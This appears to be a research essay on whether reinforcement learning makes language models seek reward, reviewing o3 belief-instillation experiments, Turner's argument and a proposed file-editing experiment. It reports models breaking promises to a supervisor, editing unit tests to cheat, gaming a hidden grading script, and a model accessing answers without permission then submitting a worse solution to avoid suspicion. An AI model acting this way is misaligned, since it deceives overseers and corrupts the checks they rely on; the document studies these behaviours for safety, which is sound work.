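The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, which had an action that reset their own needs, may have needed even less. One task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents solved it in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In another task, the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. But the agents chose among their seven actions almost at random, and completely random choice would use the reset about once every seven steps. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, found a similar collapse with a reward that a computer search had selected for helping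 agents learn. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136 when the agents had a free reset. Reinforcement alone or chance can lead an agent to press a reset, so the presses alone aren't evidence of a channel model.

### Telling o3 what its grader wants

A better test is to change what a system believes about a link, without rewarding it for anything, and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and, in more detail, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The link was the rater, here the automated grader that scores the model's answers. They used four versions of o3, from early to late in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

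Describing the grader in the prompt sometimes works. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. But models often recognize such a description as a test and do what they think the testers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. In one set, the documents described OpenAI's grader as preferring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring explicit loops. They trained a second copy of the model on the reverse.

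The opposing preference is there because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and write comprehensions to please the users. The measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is the share of answers with feature *f*. In the first term the grader *G* prefers *f* and the other party *D* prefers its opposite, and in the second term they have swapped. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party rewarded and never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

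Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew in each case from the early version to the late one. The gaps between those other parties changed little, so the late version wasn't simply more responsive to whatever it had read. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two of the other sets.

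In the promise task, the model had to assure a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its work. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

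| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often with this belief as it had before reading any documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped breaking its promise.

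### What o3 knew, and about what

One run that Højmark and colleagues picked out is much better evidence of a channel model than grade inflation is. In that run, the late version recalled that leadership treated any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it should therefore make the promise and use the tool anyway. It had beliefs about how its action would affect the test results and how those results would affect its grade.

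The model also had to locate itself, that is, recognize that the documents applied to it. They were about OpenAI's graders in general, and in another selected run the model reasoned that, as ChatGPT, it had to write code that such graders would score well. Results for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, may show what happens when this step is harder, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and not Kimi's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of Kimi and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks by editing the unit test files. On list comprehensions, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. But Redwood had also found that Kimi learned the cheating less thoroughly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of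 self-location.

When o3 switched from double to single quotation marks because it believed the grader preferred them, it was trying to please the grader but did not interfere with it. The experiments show that models held a belief about the link and were ready to act on it. These are two of the conditions for a planned intervention, but most of the tasks did not measure intervention. Redwood's models did change a link when they edited the test files, though they had learned to do so through reward. The documents never mentioned test files, yet these models were also more sensitive to beliefs about graders, so a habit of cheating and a more general use of knowledge about the channel may develop together.

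Some other behaviour that Højmark and colleagues review comes closer to a planned intervention. One version of o3 found a hidden grading script in its working folder and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. This is much like holding a photograph in front of a camera. The model had to know where the script was and what it checked for. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." This required it to predict how people would react.

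Researchers have also looked for such knowledge inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is causal evidence that the model used something like a channel model, but not that it represented the computation by which it chose its answers.

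The o3 experiments can't show whether the model used a self-model either. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which requires a channel model and self-location. Or it might want approval because it expects low scores to make training change its goals, and that expectation is a self-model. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both motives, and a model with either one would break its promise when it believed the grader rewarded doing so. Their documents varied what each party wanted but didn't change o3's beliefs about its own workings.

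It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. The rise comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have made o3 a reward-seeker without doing the same to Olmo, or the documents may have worked less well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result in a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to adjust their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

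### Does reward become the goal?

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that it doesn't generally do so. By an agent that wants reward, he means one that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

His main example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing just before, which was mostly about recognizing trash, grabbing it and dropping it in. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, which would give it a good channel model. But no thought about seizing the button has ever led to a press, so training has never strengthened such a thought, and the robot has no motive to use the model.

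Turner argues that although training selects for whatever earns the most reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that aim to pass on their genes.

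Turner also gives a reason why a clever agent with self-knowledge might avoid the button. An agent that wants trash in the can may foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press, until it no longer bothered with trash. So it declines, like the realistic chess program that refused a new utility function. If he is right, a self-model would make this kind of agent less likely to interfere with its reward.

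In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes REINFORCE and PPO. These algorithms adjust the policy directly, without learning a separate model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximizer, but doubts that training will produce anything like AIXI. He also says he has not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers make models like o3.

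Michael Cohen's reply considers an agent that keeps meeting new games. The agent reads its score while it plays and changes its strategy in response, whereas the trash robot's reward goes only to the training algorithm. Every game therefore strengthens the agent's computation that finds out what raises the score and then does it. The agent might still reject a score it had faked, but its thoughts about the score have led to reward many times, while the robot's thoughts about the button never had.

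Turner's restriction doesn't exclude planners, either. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, and the network it produces may still predict consequences and choose between them. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's choices reveal a model of its environment, whatever algorithm trained the agent. In the promise task, o3 made a short plan when it predicted how the grader would respond to an honest refusal and decided against refusing for that reason.

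Turner's argument shows that a trained agent need not adopt reward as its goal. It gives much less reason to expect that a language model won't do so when it already knows about graders and then trains on a wide range of graded tasks.

### When training favours reward-seeking

Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks might make a difference. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, thinking about reward can help with both, but a trick for mazes helps only with mazes. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. If there is only one task, a trick for that task and working out what the grader rewards can each help in all 1,000 rounds. If designers split the rounds evenly among 100 tasks, each trick can help in only ten rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 1,000.

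*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking thoughts are at the start, the more varied the training has to be before they dominate. This relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in their initial probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. They checked it empirically across different reinforcement learning set-ups. Most discussion of why traits spread has relied on qualitative arguments, and they propose measurement as a common way to compare and test those arguments. Researchers could use this approach to test the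 argument that varied training favours reward-seeking.

One way to calculate how fast a trait will spread is the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning. In a simple form, a small update changes the average level of a trait *z* by about

$$\Delta \bar z \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward *r* rise and fall together. Suppose that a model works out what the grader checks in 10% of its answers, and that these answers earn 0.8 on average while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the trait spreads. If none of the answers has the trait, the covariance is zero, and the trait can't spread however well it would have paid. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates both effects in a small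 simulated policy, with a trait that had no place in the reward function.

Turner's trash robot has never acted on a thought about its reward button, so training has no such behavior to reinforce. A language model, by contrast, has read about tests and graders, and a few of its early answers may well take them into account. If those few answers earn more reward, they are enough for training to start making the behavior more common.

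Models that study the grader may not earn more reward than models that try to do what the user wants. Doing what the user wants also works across many environments, so varied training favours that strategy too. Where a test passes only correct code, both kinds of model can receive the same reward, and training then doesn't select between them. The model that studies the grader gains an advantage where the test accepts something the user wouldn't. How often that happens during training may therefore matter as much as how varied the training is.

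### Separating knowledge of the channel from knowledge of oneself

To test whether a self-model adds anything, an experimenter would have to vary channel knowledge and self-knowledge independently and measure how often the system intervenes. None of the experiments above does this. Africa and Ting changed the channel, and Højmark and colleagues changed only beliefs about the channel.

Their method of teaching with documents could be extended to do both. Suppose researchers start with a model that already seeks reward, such as Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, and make four copies. Two copies learn from documents that a certain file sets the grade for each answer and how to edit it. The other two read equally long documents in which the file only records the time. One copy in each pair also reads an accurate description of how it computes its answers, and the other reads about an unrelated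 machine. All four then work on coding tasks in a folder that contains the file. The rates below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

| What the copy has learned | Edits the file, if a channel model is enough | Edits the file, if a self-model is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Its own workings only | 2% | 2% |
| The channel only | 30% | 2% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

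The result for the copy that has learned only about the channel answers the question. With 300 runs per copy, about as many as Højmark and colleagues used for each condition in the promise task, the standard error on a rate of 30% is 2.6 percentage points, so the researchers could easily distinguish 30% from 2%. They could probably also detect a smaller contribution from self-knowledge, such as a rise from 20% to 30%.

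No copy should be rewarded beforehand for editing the file, or the experiment might measure a habit. All four should have equally good reason to think the file in the folder concerns their own answers, so that self-location does not vary between them. The description of the model's workings should leave out reward, because "high scores will change your weights" is partly a fact about the channel.

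The hardest problem in testing language models is that they have already read a great deal about language models. Researchers can't easily produce a copy that knows nothing about itself, but they could teach one a false account of how it computes its answers. If that copy edited the file that determines its reward as often as an unaltered copy did, interfering with reward would not require an accurate self-model. To test an agent with no self-model, researchers would probably have to build a small agent from scratch and choose what its world model can represent.

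*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment with part of this structure. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions mostly about itself and then rated each answer from 0 to 9, and the rating became the answer's reward. In 30 runs, the request for a rating told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, the request only asked what reward the model would give. Training did not reward the act of giving a high rating, so the model could raise its reward only by writing answers that it would then rate highly. The runs ended very differently. In one, the model began announcing that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks, in effect persuading itself to rate the answer highly. But the longer request conveyed both that the rating mattered for training and that training would change the model, so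 a difference between the two groups could come from channel knowledge, self-knowledge or both.

The researchers could also put the score somewhere harder for the four copies to reach, such as the memory of the program that runs them, where a careless edit would end the session. Knowing about the channel might be enough to make a copy try to change the score. A copy that also knew it depended on that program would have a reason to edit more carefully or leave the score alone. The researchers should therefore count the sessions each copy crashes as well as the scores it changes.
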